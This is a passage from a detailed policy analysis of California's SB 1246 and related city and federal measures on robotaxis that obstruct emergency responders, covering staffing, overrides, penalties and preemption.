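The Senate Committee on Transportation found no agreement among academics on how many vehicles one person should supervise. Recommended ratios in other studies ranged from one person for every 2 vehicles to one for every 12. According to research the committee cited, performance might suffer if demand surged while one person was supervising nine vehicles.

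The Assembly committee's staff concluded that research suggested a ratio of one person to five cars but that having more cars per person was "still safe". "Still safe" is too strong, given the warning about surges, and nothing in the study supports having one person monitor 40 vehicles. The staff argued more convincingly that the cars' need for help will change as their software improves and that a number in a statute is hard to update.

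The industry association wanted the Legislature to wait to see how the new 30-second limit for reaching remote staff worked. Legislative staff agreed, and also called a $5,000 fine for missing the ratio overly burdensome. The burden would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one a day, a company that ignored the ratio all year would owe about $1.8 million, probably less than the cost of hiring several hundred people.

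The committee removed the ratio in June. Cortese accepted the change but told the hearing he still thought remote operations needed more oversight. The enacted law keeps only the general duty to have enough remote staff.

### Where remote staff work and what license they hold

The March text would have required all remote staff and technicians to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license. Companies would also have had to enroll them in the state's Employer Pull Notice program, which lets employers monitor their drivers' records.

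Cortese and the bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, argued that long distances could delay signals between the car and the person helping it, and that people elsewhere might not know California's traffic laws. A federal Senate hearing had revealed that about half of Waymo's remote assistants worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, so the license rule would have affected nearly all of them.

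Opponents replied that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants as if they did the same job. The Assembly committee's staff agreed and thought assistants, who do not drive, did not need an American license. The staff also worried that the California requirement would shut out workers from other states.

The argument about traffic laws was better than this reply suggests, because an assistant who tells a car whether it may cross a closed lane needs to know the local rules even if they don't operate the brakes. But a license is only rough evidence of that knowledge, and a company could instead train its assistants in California law and test them.

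SEIU also argued that because AVs replace human drivers in the United States, the new jobs they create should be in the United States too. This is a coherent economic reason for keeping assistants in the country, but it does little to show that assistants abroad make the streets less safe.

The staff proposed that remote drivers and technicians hold a license from any state, with no license requirement for assistants. The requirement for technicians was also later dropped, and the enacted law regulates only remote drivers. Waymo says it uses no remote drivers, so the final rule would not require it to move or replace any of the staff who prompted the dispute.

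### The emergency steering wheel

The March text required every driverless commercial AV to have an emergency steering wheel that first responders, technicians and tow operators could reach. These workers had to be able to steer and brake the vehicle and move it out of the way. The requirement would have forced Zoox to redesign its vehicle.

Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that lawmakers had already dealt with overrides in AB 1777, the 2024 law, and should let it take effect first. This was a fair argument for Waymo's cars, which have a manual override, but it did not resolve the concern about Zoox, because that law does not require vehicles to have one.

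The bill still required a steering wheel when the Senate voted in May. By the June hearing, Cortese had replaced that requirement with a manual override system that could disable the vehicle, put it in neutral and turn it off. This would let firefighters push the vehicle aside. Zoox would not need to add a steering wheel, but someone would still have to design an override that worked from inside the vehicle.

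Megan Subers, who represented the California Professional Firefighters at the hearing, said her members most often raised the need for a way to get into a vehicle and disable it. She described blocked stations, damaged hoses, and crews who found a passenger asleep or unresponsive in a locked AV. She said the San Francisco fire department and its union had asked companies for an override that crews could use themselves but had not received one.

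The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that Waymo's cars already had an override, but a control inside a car is of limited use to firefighters if the company has to release it first. The provision of AB 1777 that guarantees them access took effect nine days after the hearing.

The staff proposed requiring an override inside cars with driving controls and, for cars without them, the remote options now in section 38803. The staff's main concern was a possible conflict with federal law.

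Boot called the change a significant improvement but still objected to putting vehicle design rules in state law. The enacted text moves even closer to her position by dropping the override requirement for vehicles with manual controls. It keeps the remote options for vehicles without them. Existing models may not change much, since Waymo's cars already have an override, but a future manufacturer could leave it out and rely on the remote options.

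Cortese told the committee that he still believed first responders should be able to disable a malfunctioning AV without waiting for remote help. The enacted law does not guarantee this for vehicles without manual controls.

### Later additions and the final votes

The Legislature strengthened the bill in a few places. Assembly Transportation Committee staff proposed the duty to tell cities about fleetwide failures in the same amendments that removed the staffing ratio. The enacted law also requires companies to secure enough network capacity and to confirm that they have received a geofencing message, and it bans deploying vehicles that do not comply with the rules on manual controls. The July analysis mentions none of these three provisions, so lawmakers probably added them later in the summer. They seem to have added the 1 July 2028 start date then too.

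Other changes reduced the cost to the state. In May, the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the California Highway Patrol would need new staff costing millions of dollars a year, mainly to approve override systems and develop training rules. The DMV's cost for writing regulations was about $115,000. Cortese had already removed a plan for the Highway Patrol to register technicians' employers and added a requirement that contractors employ at least 50 technicians. In June, the Assembly committee removed the requirement that the patrol approve overrides.

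These amendments softened the industry's opposition. At the June hearing, Boot changed her association's position from opposed to "oppose unless amended", and Waymo's representative said the bill was moving in the right direction. Boot said her remaining concerns were vehicle design, local enforcement of state permits, and some definitions. The enacted law includes concessions on all three.

Lori Wilson, who chaired the committee, supported the amended bill. She thought the DMV's new regulations were comprehensive but said companies had to respond better when their cars got stuck. Cortese had good reason to accept her committee's changes, because his 2024 bill to give cities more control over robotaxis had died there.

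Senator Dave Cortese's office announced that the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file in August. The committee holds costly bills there before deciding which may proceed. By 19 August, the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Assembly, Conklin reported for the League of California Cities.

The Assembly passed SB 1246 by 65 votes to 11 on 30 August, according to the legislative history in GovBuddy. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the text, and it approved the amendments by 28 to 7 the next day. The Senate had passed the bill by 27 to 9 in May, when the text still included provisions for a staffing ratio, a 20-minute target and an emergency steering wheel.

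## City and federal action on the same problem

In July 2026, while SB 1246 was still in the Assembly, a San Francisco supervisor, the federal road safety regulator and a Bay Area congressman each announced a response to robotaxis that block emergency crews. As of early December, none is known to have led to a charge that a company has to pay.

### San Francisco's proposed fee

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan, who represents District 1, wants AV companies to pay when their vehicles get in the way of emergency services. ABC7 San Francisco called this a "fine" in its headline, but Chan called it a "cost recovery fee" in her statement. It would apply when an AV impedes an emergency response or "causes a false emergency report". The latter might include a company calling 911 about an unresponsive passenger who turns out to be asleep.

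A fine punishes a company and can be much larger than the harm done, whereas a cost recovery fee only repays the city's expenses. Chan has not announced any fee amounts, but they could be small. If an engine and its crew cost the city $600 an hour, a ten-minute obstruction would justify a fee of about $100. Even if the city added the cost of dispatchers' time and paperwork, the total would be far below SB 1246's $10,000.

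But the fee could cover incidents that SB 1246 misses. Chan's statement includes no minimum time and no requirement that someone request a technician. Most of the obstructions that San Francisco's fire crews timed in 2023 ended within ten minutes, so a company would owe the fee under her proposal but could not face the state's larger penalty. The city could also bill a company without suing first, though it might have to sue if the company refused to pay.

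In July, Chan's office told ABC7 that the city attorney was drafting the legislation. The office expected to present the measure to the full board within months and hoped it would take effect in 2026. Late that month, Chan said in an Instagram video that she was still working on the fee structure, as Jerold Chinn reported for The Voice of San Francisco. She also wanted a full account of how AVs had affected emergencies. The city would need that account to justify the size of a fee. No later progress, including a board vote, seems to have become public. When ABC7 asked Mayor Daniel Lurie about the plan, he spoke of improvements and working with the companies but neither endorsed nor rejected the fee.

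### Whether the city can charge it

Chan does not appear to have explained publicly which legal power the city would use. Section 21 of the Vehicle Code generally bars cities from passing ordinances on matters the code covers, unless the code expressly allows it. Mission Local (2026) pointed out that even the mayor has little authority over standards for AVs, because the CPUC and the DMV hold that power. If San Francisco made it an offense for a robotaxi to block a fire engine for five minutes, a company would have a good chance of defeating the ordinance in court.

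A charge for the city's own work is easier to defend because it does not tell a company how to operate its cars. But under the state constitution, a local charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of a service can count as a tax, which needs voters' approval. If Chan set the fee at $5,000 per incident to deter companies, they could argue that it was an unapproved tax or a fine for conduct the state already regulates.

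Section 38806(e) of SB 1246 preserves a city's other enforcement powers. This would help San Francisco rebut the argument that the Legislature meant the bill's civil penalties for blocking emergency crews to be the only remedy. But the section gives the city no new powers, so if the Vehicle Code already bars a local fine, the city still could not impose one.

A company could also argue that billing for costs is not enforcement, so section 38806(e) does not cover it. The city would then have to rely on its ordinary power to charge for services, as it must anyway until section 38806 becomes operative on 1 July 2028. After that date, San Francisco could in principle bill a company for a crew's time and also sue for the state penalty over the same car. A judge might treat the bill as a mitigating circumstance and reduce the penalty.

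San Diego's city council also called for more safeguards around robotaxis in September 2026 (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). A city needs no special legal power to make such a request, but companies can ignore it without being fined.

### The federal warning letter

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. Over several months, he wrote, the agency had found a "clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). It had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

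Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term meaning that a system lacks an ability it needs even though nothing in it has broken. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and he was right, at least in a large city. San Francisco's fire department gets roughly 500 calls on an ordinary day, and more than a thousand Waymo cars drive in the area.

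NHTSA did not identify any incidents or name the companies that received the letter, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The letter is good evidence that the regulator took the problem seriously, but it has no figures, so it can't be used to estimate how often AVs block crews or for how long.

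#### What the companies had to do by the end of July

In the letter, NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with developers "by month's end to hear your solutions", but it set no date for finishing the fixes. A week later, Morrison said that the agency planned to hold the meetings in the coming weeks, according to Transport Topics (2026). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes a stricter demand, saying that Morrison gave the companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem.

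In *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fischer (2026) described the letter as a call to action, not a binding rule. The letter contains no performance standard, but Morrison warned that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that do not address significant safety concerns.

Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and no account of what the companies offered at the meetings seems to be public. The closest thing to a response was Waymo's 28 July statement supporting a bill in Congress on the same subject.

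#### Recalls and investigations

As of 15 July, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into interference with first responders, according to Axios, and it does not appear to have opened one since. Waymo has faced other federal action in 2026, but not as a result of the letter.

Waymo decided on 8 June, a month before Morrison wrote, to issue one recall because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. The recall report (NHTSA, 2026) describes a software update that helps the cars recognize these zones and slow down, and improves how they respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in one. The latter change is relevant to Morrison's complaint but would not help an ambulance on an ordinary city street. The update may not have been enough even on freeways, since three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame before the DMV's freeway ban in November.

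On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a recall query, the agency checks whether an earlier recall dealt with a defect properly. This one is about cars that break the rules around school buses, not cars that block emergency crews.

A federal recall can change the software in every Waymo car in the country, which no city lawsuit under SB 1246 could do. But NHTSA does not normally punish a company for delaying one ambulance. Morrison noted in his letter that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. Those penalties mostly come from state law, and Axios reported that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same conduct.

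#### New guidance, but no binding rule

On 30 July, NHTSA announced that it was updating its technical guidance for AVs for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover remote assistance, how the vehicles interact with emergency responders, and what they do after a crash, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Companies are not legally required to follow the guidance. City transportation officials sent the agency their recommendations in September, according to NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

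In the same announcement, NHTSA committed $5 million to a three-year project to help develop the first performance standards for AVs. The agency wants the work to lead to a single national standard that replaces differing state rules. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's summer 2026 survey, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety responded that the project should not replace binding federal requirements. The center added that Congress would have to act before the new standards could displace state law.

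### Mullin's bill and the SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from San Mateo, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in late July. Much of the bill resembles AB 1777, California's 2024 law on emergency communication. The table compares the bill's terms, as Fischer describes them, with California's rules.

| | Mullin's bill | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline for emergency officials | 30-second response, starting within 90 days of enactment | 30-second response, since July 2026 |
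| Orders to avoid an area | Compliance within two minutes, for up to 72 hours | Company tells its fleet within two minutes; officials can extend the order |
| Instructions for crews | Standard guide and rescue sheet, updated within five days of a material change | Interaction plan, updated every year |
| Technician at the scene | Not among the terms Fischer lists | Immediate dispatch on request, from July 2028 |
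| Money penalty | Federal civil penalty | Up to $5,000 or $10,000, from July 2028 |

A rescue sheet shows crews where they can safely cut into a vehicle and how to disconnect its power. Under the bill, companies would have to send the sheet and the guide to every first responder agency where they operate. The documents would also have to be publicly searchable within ten days of submission.

The federal bill would make the most difference in states without a law like AB 1777. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said that many of the bill's measures were already in place in his city, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Officials said Waymo also had many of them in place, so the company could support the bill without changing much of what it does. Lurie also supported the bill, saying it would give local governments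 and companies a clearer framework for emergencies.

Mullin's bill would give NHTSA two years to issue a rule setting minimum performance standards for how AVs support emergency work. The agency could, for example, require a company to show that its cars recognize flares or make room for a fire engine on a narrow street. In this respect the bill could go further than SB 1246, which mostly deals with what happens after a car has failed to do these things.

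NHTSA would enforce the federal bill under the section of law it already uses to seek civil penalties from carmakers. The maximum penalty per violation under that section is more than twice SB 1246's $10,000. But a city could not bring the case or keep the money, and a federal agency may not want to bring a case over a single blocked ambulance.

Mullin had earlier introduced a bill that would make manufacturers collect and release more safety data, including reports of vehicles that stop suddenly or block emergency responders. The data could help California cities, which have little information on how long such obstructions last.

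The SELF DRIVE Act (HR 7390), a much broader bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would create a national framework for regulating AVs. It would allow certain AVs to operate without manual controls and limit what states and cities can regulate.

Neither bill had passed the House as of summer 2026, when the status of both was last clear, and neither is known to have become law by early December. House members left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation funding bill that a committee approved in the spring. The Eno Center thought Congress could still add language on passenger AVs to the funding bill or pass a separate one, but considered either unlikely in the current session. Fischer was more optimistic, arguing that lawmakers had a real chance to include rules on emergency crews. Any bill that has not passed when the current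 Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

### When federal law displaces state law

Under the federal Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. In its April analysis of SB 1246, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed three forms:

- Express preemption, where Congress states in an act which state laws it displaces.
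- Field preemption, where Congress intends federal law alone to govern a whole subject.
- Conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve.

The committee concluded in April that preemption was "not an issue" at that time. The March text it was considering still required an emergency steering wheel, but the committee looked mainly at the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that might never become law. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation was more worried about the Safety Act, the federal motor vehicle safety law already in force.

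#### Vehicle design

The Safety Act limits states most when they regulate how companies build vehicles. If a federal safety standard is in effect, a state's standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance must be identical to it, so a carmaker can sell one brake design nationwide. This requirement does not apply if no federal standard covers that aspect, but a company can still argue that a state rule obstructs federal policy.

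Section 38803 of SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to release, move or switch off a commercial AV that has no manual controls. It is the part of the act most open to legal challenge because it affects what a vehicle has to be able to do. Zoox could argue that California is setting a design standard. It could also argue that the state is obstructing a federal decision, since NHTSA has granted the company an exemption to carry paying passengers in a vehicle without a steering wheel.

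California would have a good defense today against a claim that federal law preempts section 38803. The exemption frees Zoox from certain federal standards, but it does not guarantee the vehicle access to every state's roads. No federal standard appears to cover how remote staff release a stuck AV, so section 38803 has no such standard to differ from. A company can also comply in any of three ways, none of which requires a steering wheel or pedals.

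That answer could weaken as NHTSA rewrites its standards. The agency has proposed changes to its braking standard and plans to change the one on controls and displays. According to the Eno Center, the braking changes would remove the requirement for a foot-operated brake in AVs. They would make it harder for a state to require pedals but would not affect remote release. A federal standard on how AVs interact with emergency crews would threaten section 38803 more, because it could cover the same aspect of performance. Mullin's bill would require NHTSA to write one. If Congress wants to let California go further, the safest course would be to say so in the bill.

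#### Operations and traffic

States have traditionally decided who may drive, what the traffic laws are and how to punish people who break them. Most of SB 1246 falls within these areas. The duty to send a technician and the rules on remote staff apply to the company, whatever vehicle it uses. The $10,000 penalty resembles the fine for a driver who blocks a fire engine, except that the company pays it.

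A challenge to these parts under current federal law would probably fail. The Safety Act does not regulate how many people a robotaxi company employs or how soon it clears a street. A company can avoid the penalty by sending someone quickly, which weakens any argument that a heavy penalty in effect forces it to redesign its cars. Morrison's letter also makes it harder to claim that penalties for blocking emergency crews obstruct federal policy, since he cited the penalties on human drivers with approval.

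The rule that remote drivers must hold a suitable license is fairly safe from legal challenge for the same reason. A company could challenge the requirement that they work in the United States by arguing that a state may not restrict foreign commerce in this way, even if no federal law on AVs existed. Waymo says it uses no remote drivers, so it has little reason to bring such a case.

#### What Congress could change

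The SELF DRIVE Act could preempt state and local rules on autonomous vehicles (AVs), but accounts differ on which ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill explicitly states that it would preempt all state and local laws and regulations on AVs. According to the Eno Center, it would preempt state or local rules that prohibit deploying autonomous passenger vehicles.

On the committee's reading, nearly all of SB 1246 could be invalidated, including the 30-minute penalty, because the act applies only to AVs. On the Eno Center's reading, a city could probably still sue over a blocked ambulance, since a penalty does not prohibit deployment. Section 38803 would still be vulnerable because it requires the DMV to refuse permission to deploy. A company might also challenge the rule that ties some of the DMV's permit decisions to a certificate of compliance.

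SB 1246's penalties also cover driverless trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act would let the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, preempt state laws it finds more stringent than federal rules. If Congress passed that provision, SB 1246 might become less enforceable against trucks while still applying to Waymo's cars.

In a letter on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a pilot program that AV companies could choose to join and that would override differing state laws, Fischer reported. The effect on California's fines would depend on which state laws Congress let the program override. If it overrode only those on vehicle design, California could still fine a participating company for leaving a car in front of an ambulance.

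#### No known lawsuit against SB 1246

No lawsuit over SB 1246 is known as of early December 2026. One reason to wait is that federal courts generally hear a challenge only when the injury is real and fairly immediate, and the act does not apply until July 2028. A company could sue before then if it had to redesign a vehicle or spend heavily to comply in time. Zoox would have the strongest such claim, but only if its vehicle cannot already do what section 38803 requires.

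The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies in summer 2026, alleging that the DMV did not properly analyze the economic costs and human harm of allowing driverless trucks. The case concerns the DMV's April regulations, so SB 1246's penalties would remain in place even if the union won completely.

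## Supporters, opponents and their arguments about the penalty

Unions, firefighters and police groups backed SB 1246, and most of the autonomous vehicle industry opposed it. Waymo, the company most likely to face the fines, did not formally join either side. Many of the published arguments date from spring 2026 and address much stricter versions of the bill, so some do not apply to the law Newsom signed.

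### Who took which side

| Group | Position | What it has at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEIU California | Sponsor | Represents public employees and campaigns alongside rideshare drivers |
| Teamsters, and unions of bus and rail workers | Support | Members drive for a living |
| California Professional Firefighters, highway patrol officers, police chiefs | Support | Members have to deal with stuck cars |
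| League of California Cities | Support | Cities run emergency services and would receive the penalties |
| Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, Zoox, Nuro, Tesla | Opposed | Would bear the duties and the fines, now or when they start driverless service |
| Makers and developers of driverless trucks | Opposed | Their vehicles may break down far from any technician |
| Chambers of commerce and technology groups | Opposed | Want fewer rules and more investment |
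| United Spinal Association | Opposed | Speaks for people with spinal cord injuries, many of whom have few ways to travel |

The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance listed 37 companies and groups against the bill and five for it in advance of its 1 July hearing. The count is a poor measure of strength, because one of the five was the state's labor federation, which represents many unions. About a third of the opponents build or develop trucks. The bill also covered driverless trucks, though no company was yet using them commercially in California.

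The list of supporters had been longer in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee counted 13. Five were road-safety and consumer groups, including the National Safety Council and the Center for Auto Safety, and none of the five is on the June or July list. They may have lost interest as the bill changed or may not have written again. The police chiefs joined later, and Senator Dave Cortese's office named them among the supporters after the final vote.

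Waymo is not named as a supporter or opponent in the April, June and July lists, but it is not neutral, since it has long belonged to the industry association that led the opposition. Its statements suggest that it accepts duties to communicate with emergency crews but does not want outsiders to decide how it runs its fleet. In June its representative told lawmakers that the bill was moving in the right direction, and in July it endorsed Representative Kevin Mullin's federal bill, which has similar hotline rules. But it told the CPUC that companies should make the final decisions about their cars in an emergency.

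Waymo does not appear to have stated a position on the $10,000 penalty. The bill may burden Waymo less than it burdens smaller rivals, because a team of technicians costs less per car when it serves 1,200 cars than 50.

### Reactions to the signing

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority is the only public body known to have commented soon after the signing. On 6 October, it wrote that the law would improve transportation in the city and hold autonomous vehicle companies accountable. In January 2023, the authority had already asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout San Francisco, as the Assembly Committee on Transportation noted. Neither the companies nor the unions seem to have published their own reactions to the signing.

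Newsom had vetoed other bills on autonomous vehicles that were stricter or harder to carry out. In 2023 he called a requirement for human operators in heavy trucks "unnecessary", saying existing law gave the state enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024, complaining that its supporters had not accepted his office's amendments. That year he also vetoed a reporting bill, saying he supported its intent but the DMV could not meet the timetable. SB 1246 avoided some of these problems because Cortese had accepted many amendments and the DMV had until July 2028 to prepare.

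Politics may also have influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 1246. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had pressed the governor to sign nine AI bills and had said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven. SB 1246 may not have been one of them, since SEIU is not among the cosponsors Johnson names, so the report is weak evidence that Newsom signed the bill to please the unions.

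### Who should deal with a stuck car

The best argument for the bill is that robotaxi companies should pay for their own breakdowns. A company collects the fares, but public employees have to spend time moving its car when it blocks a fire engine. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* quotes Theresa Rutherford, president of the Northern California union local, after the Assembly vote on 30 August: "First responders should not be roadside assistance to AV corporations' fleets."

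In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, California Professional Firefighters, a federation of firefighters' unions, similarly argued that moving a driverless car takes firefighters away from life-saving work and puts them and the public at risk. The federation praised three parts of the March text: California licenses for all remote operators, quick removal of cars that block traffic, and an override for first responders. None became law in that form, but the federation still supported the final bill.

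Senator Dave Cortese's argument changed as the bill narrowed. In the spring, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from his office, quoted him as saying that Californians should not be "test subjects for unfinished technology." By September he was making a more practical argument, that emergency crews should have "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail." The 2024 law had already required the direct line. SB 1246 mainly adds a person who comes to the scene and a fine if the road stays blocked.

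The opponents' best argument is that a specialist regulator was already addressing the problem. The 2024 law followed months of talks with companies and first responders, and the DMV then took public comments on several drafts of its rules. The industry association also cited its members' spending on training emergency crews. In its view, the DMV could see the whole pattern of a company's failures and choose a suitable remedy, while lawmakers were writing operating rules after a few well-known incidents.

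The opponents also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would discourage investment in California. There has been little sign of that since September. Waymo expanded its service areas in the state in October, and Zoox began driving in Santa Monica in November. However, the law does not apply until 2028, and the opponents made this prediction about the March version of the bill, which would have cost companies far more.

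### Jobs, safety and access for disabled people

In late April, Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, wrote in *Robotaxis* that critics saw the bill as a "transparent job-protection effort" for drivers. He pointed to a rally outside a San Francisco hearing on Waymo, where union workers and rideshare drivers had raised concerns about both job losses and public safety.

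The unions had an economic interest, and SEIU openly wanted the new jobs to be in the United States. Its public arguments were mostly about safety, though. Greenhut quotes a member of the California Gig Workers Union who welcomed new technology but added that "we don't want it at the expense of our community's safety."

The Legislature also cited jobs as a reason. In the findings that GovBuddy reprints, it mentions the displacement of transportation workers and says it wants AVs to expand in a way that protects them. But few of the enacted duties do much for employment. The requirement to send technicians should create some local jobs, and the rule that some contractors must employ at least 50 technicians may favor larger employers. The final law omits the staffing ratio, which could have required hundreds of new workers. The $10,000 penalty does not protect taxi drivers' jobs, since a company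 can avoid it by clearing the road.

Firefighters and highway patrol officers had much less reason than drivers to fear losing work to robotaxis. Their support suggests the safety problem was real, even if SEIU had other goals too.

#### The road-safety argument

Greenhut also argued that robotaxis prevent crashes, so a law that slows their spread could lead to more deaths. He cited a 2024 study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven vehicles. The study, now rather old, covered 25.3 million miles and only two bodily injury claims. Waymo drove more miles than that in California alone between July and September 2026.

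More recent federal figures also look encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of relative safety than the insurance study because they cover several companies and include no comparison with human drivers over the same distance. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that companies had told the federal road safety regulator about 218 AV crashes with injuries since 2021. Of these, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious injuries. The regulator had also received reports of two deaths.

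Neither set of figures measures the harm SB 1246 addresses. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, there may be no crash and no insurance claim against the company. A robotaxi can therefore be much safer than a human driver in traffic and still get in firefighters' way at a fire.

The safety argument is a reason to oppose the law only if the law keeps robotaxis off the road. Greenhut was writing about a bill that required one remote worker for every three vehicles, which might have kept them off the road by making the service much more expensive. A penalty for blocking a fire engine is unlikely to do that. It gives the company a reason to fix the failure and doesn't reduce the safety benefits of other trips.

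#### Access for people who cannot drive

The United Spinal Association appears as an opponent of the bill on all three committee lists. The coalition it joined argued that the bill would limit the "safety, mobility, and economic benefits" of AVs. A robotaxi can let someone who cannot drive travel without relying on a relative or booking a special van days ahead. If new costs led a company to raise fares or serve fewer neighborhoods, disabled riders could lose more than people who have other ways to get around.

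The published statements contain little evidence of how large that effect would be. The number of wheelchair-accessible rides, which companies must report to the CPUC every quarter, would be a better basis for the argument than a general reference to mobility. The law could also benefit disabled people. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may not be able to leave a stalled car, and someone waiting for an ambulance needs a clear street.

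### Do the DMV's rules already solve the problem?

In June, the industry association wrote that the bill would "directly conflict" with duties about to take effect, and asked the Legislature to wait. The Reason Foundation had similarly warned in April that the bill would disrupt two years of work on the DMV's rules.

The complaint about duplication was partly right. The Assembly Committee on Transportation agreed that the bill repeated existing requirements on reporting stuck cars and on plans for working with police.

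The argument is much weaker when applied to the penalty. The 2024 law requires a company to answer the phone within 30 seconds, but not to send anyone. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet or hours, but it does not fine the company for blocking an ambulance. A company can easily comply with both sets of rules by answering the call and, if that does not clear the road, sending a technician.

Opponents could reply that the fine adds nothing because restricting a permit is a stronger sanction. The DMV's freeway ban in November 2026 supports the claim that permit restrictions are stronger, but it concerned moving cars, and no similar restriction over a stalled car is known. If the DMV decides that one stalled-car incident does not justify action against a permit, local officials still have the option of a city lawsuit.

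The industry got much of the delay it wanted. By July 2028, when the penalty starts, the 30-second rule will have been in force for two years. If the DMV's records then show that companies almost never leave crews blocked for long, the penalty will rarely apply. But it will take effect whether or not the earlier rules have worked.

### Would city lawsuits produce a patchwork?

In April, the opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that local penalties would make enforcement vary across the state. This was a reasonable worry about the March text, which let cities sue over a company's permit and the regulations behind it. Two cities could have interpreted the same technical rule differently.

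The enacted law allows less local variation. The 30-minute limit, the maximum fine and the factors a judge must consider are the same everywhere, and a city cannot use the law to set a shorter limit. A city can only ask a court to impose a fine, although SEIU 1021 described the bill as letting local governments "impose fines." Judges may still disagree about what counts as interfering with an emergency until an appeals court settles the question.

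Enforcement will probably be uneven. San Francisco has a large legal office and years of records on robotaxis, while a small city may never find it worthwhile to sue over one car. A company's risk of a lawsuit therefore varies by city, but its duties are the same across the state, so it can run one system of technicians that meets the state limit.

City attorneys already had some power to sue robotaxi companies. Section 5417.5 of the Public Utilities Code lets them, district attorneys and the Attorney General act on any legal violation arising from a transaction in which a charter-party carrier transports passengers. Under section 5411, breaking the state's rules for these carriers is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance concluded that "robust enforcement options already exist"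 for companies that carry passengers.

Local enforcement was not new, which weakens the patchwork argument. Cities may have needed another power because the older one is poorly suited to cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine. A city would have to identify a law that the company had broken and connect the violation to a passenger transaction. That connection is harder to make when the car is driving empty to a depot. SB 1246 removes both difficulties by defining the violation and covering empty commercial vehicles.

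### Is 30 minutes too long or too short?

A city cannot seek the fine until 30 minutes have passed, which is far too long for a patient to wait. Adam Wood, the retired firefighter who testified in March, wanted access to a trapped person in less than five minutes. After the final vote, David Green, who leads SEIU's Southern California local, said the bill gave first responders the authority they need "when every second matters." That describes the right to request a technician better than it describes the fine.

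The problem for a technician is travel time. When the bill still required someone to arrive within ten minutes, Senator Scott Wiener remarked, "I wish I could get around San Francisco in 10 minutes," according to Greenhut. To argue against that rule, the opponents cited trips on remote highways and in Los Angeles traffic that would take longer than even the enacted limit allows.

The 30-minute limit looks achievable in dense cities on an ordinary day, since Waymo and Cruise reported average retrieval times of under 15 minutes in 2023. But those averages don't show how long the slowest retrievals took, and a company may struggle to meet the limit when many cars fail at once or an evacuation fills the roads.

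The half-hour limit is harder to defend for trucks. If a loaded driverless truck blocks a fire engine on a desert highway, the company may need a heavy tow truck from a distant town. Even if it sent one immediately, it might be unable to clear the road in time, and the DMV's guidelines cannot extend the limit. This is probably truck companies' best remaining argument against the law.

The Legislature could have addressed both complaints by making the fine grow with the delay. For example, a company might owe $1,000 after ten minutes and more for each further ten, with longer periods for rural highways. It would then have a reason to move the car as soon as possible. Under the enacted law, a company can be fined $10,000 if its car leaves after 31 minutes but not if it leaves after 29. The separate duty to immediately send a technician reduces this problem.

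The Reason Foundation wanted performance standards instead of detailed instructions on how to operate, a general principle that also supports a penalty of this kind. The $10,000 penalty is close to a performance standard because the company may use software, remote staff, a technician or a tow truck, as long as the car stops blocking first responders.

### Does $10,000 deter a large company?

The maximum fine is small compared with Waymo's revenue. The company completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. If an average ride brought in $20, Waymo would take in the $10,000 maximum from 500 rides, or about 14 minutes of business in the state. Waymo also had to pay almost $1 million in San Francisco parking tickets over about 18 months. A court would have to impose the maximum penalty for 96 cars to match that total.

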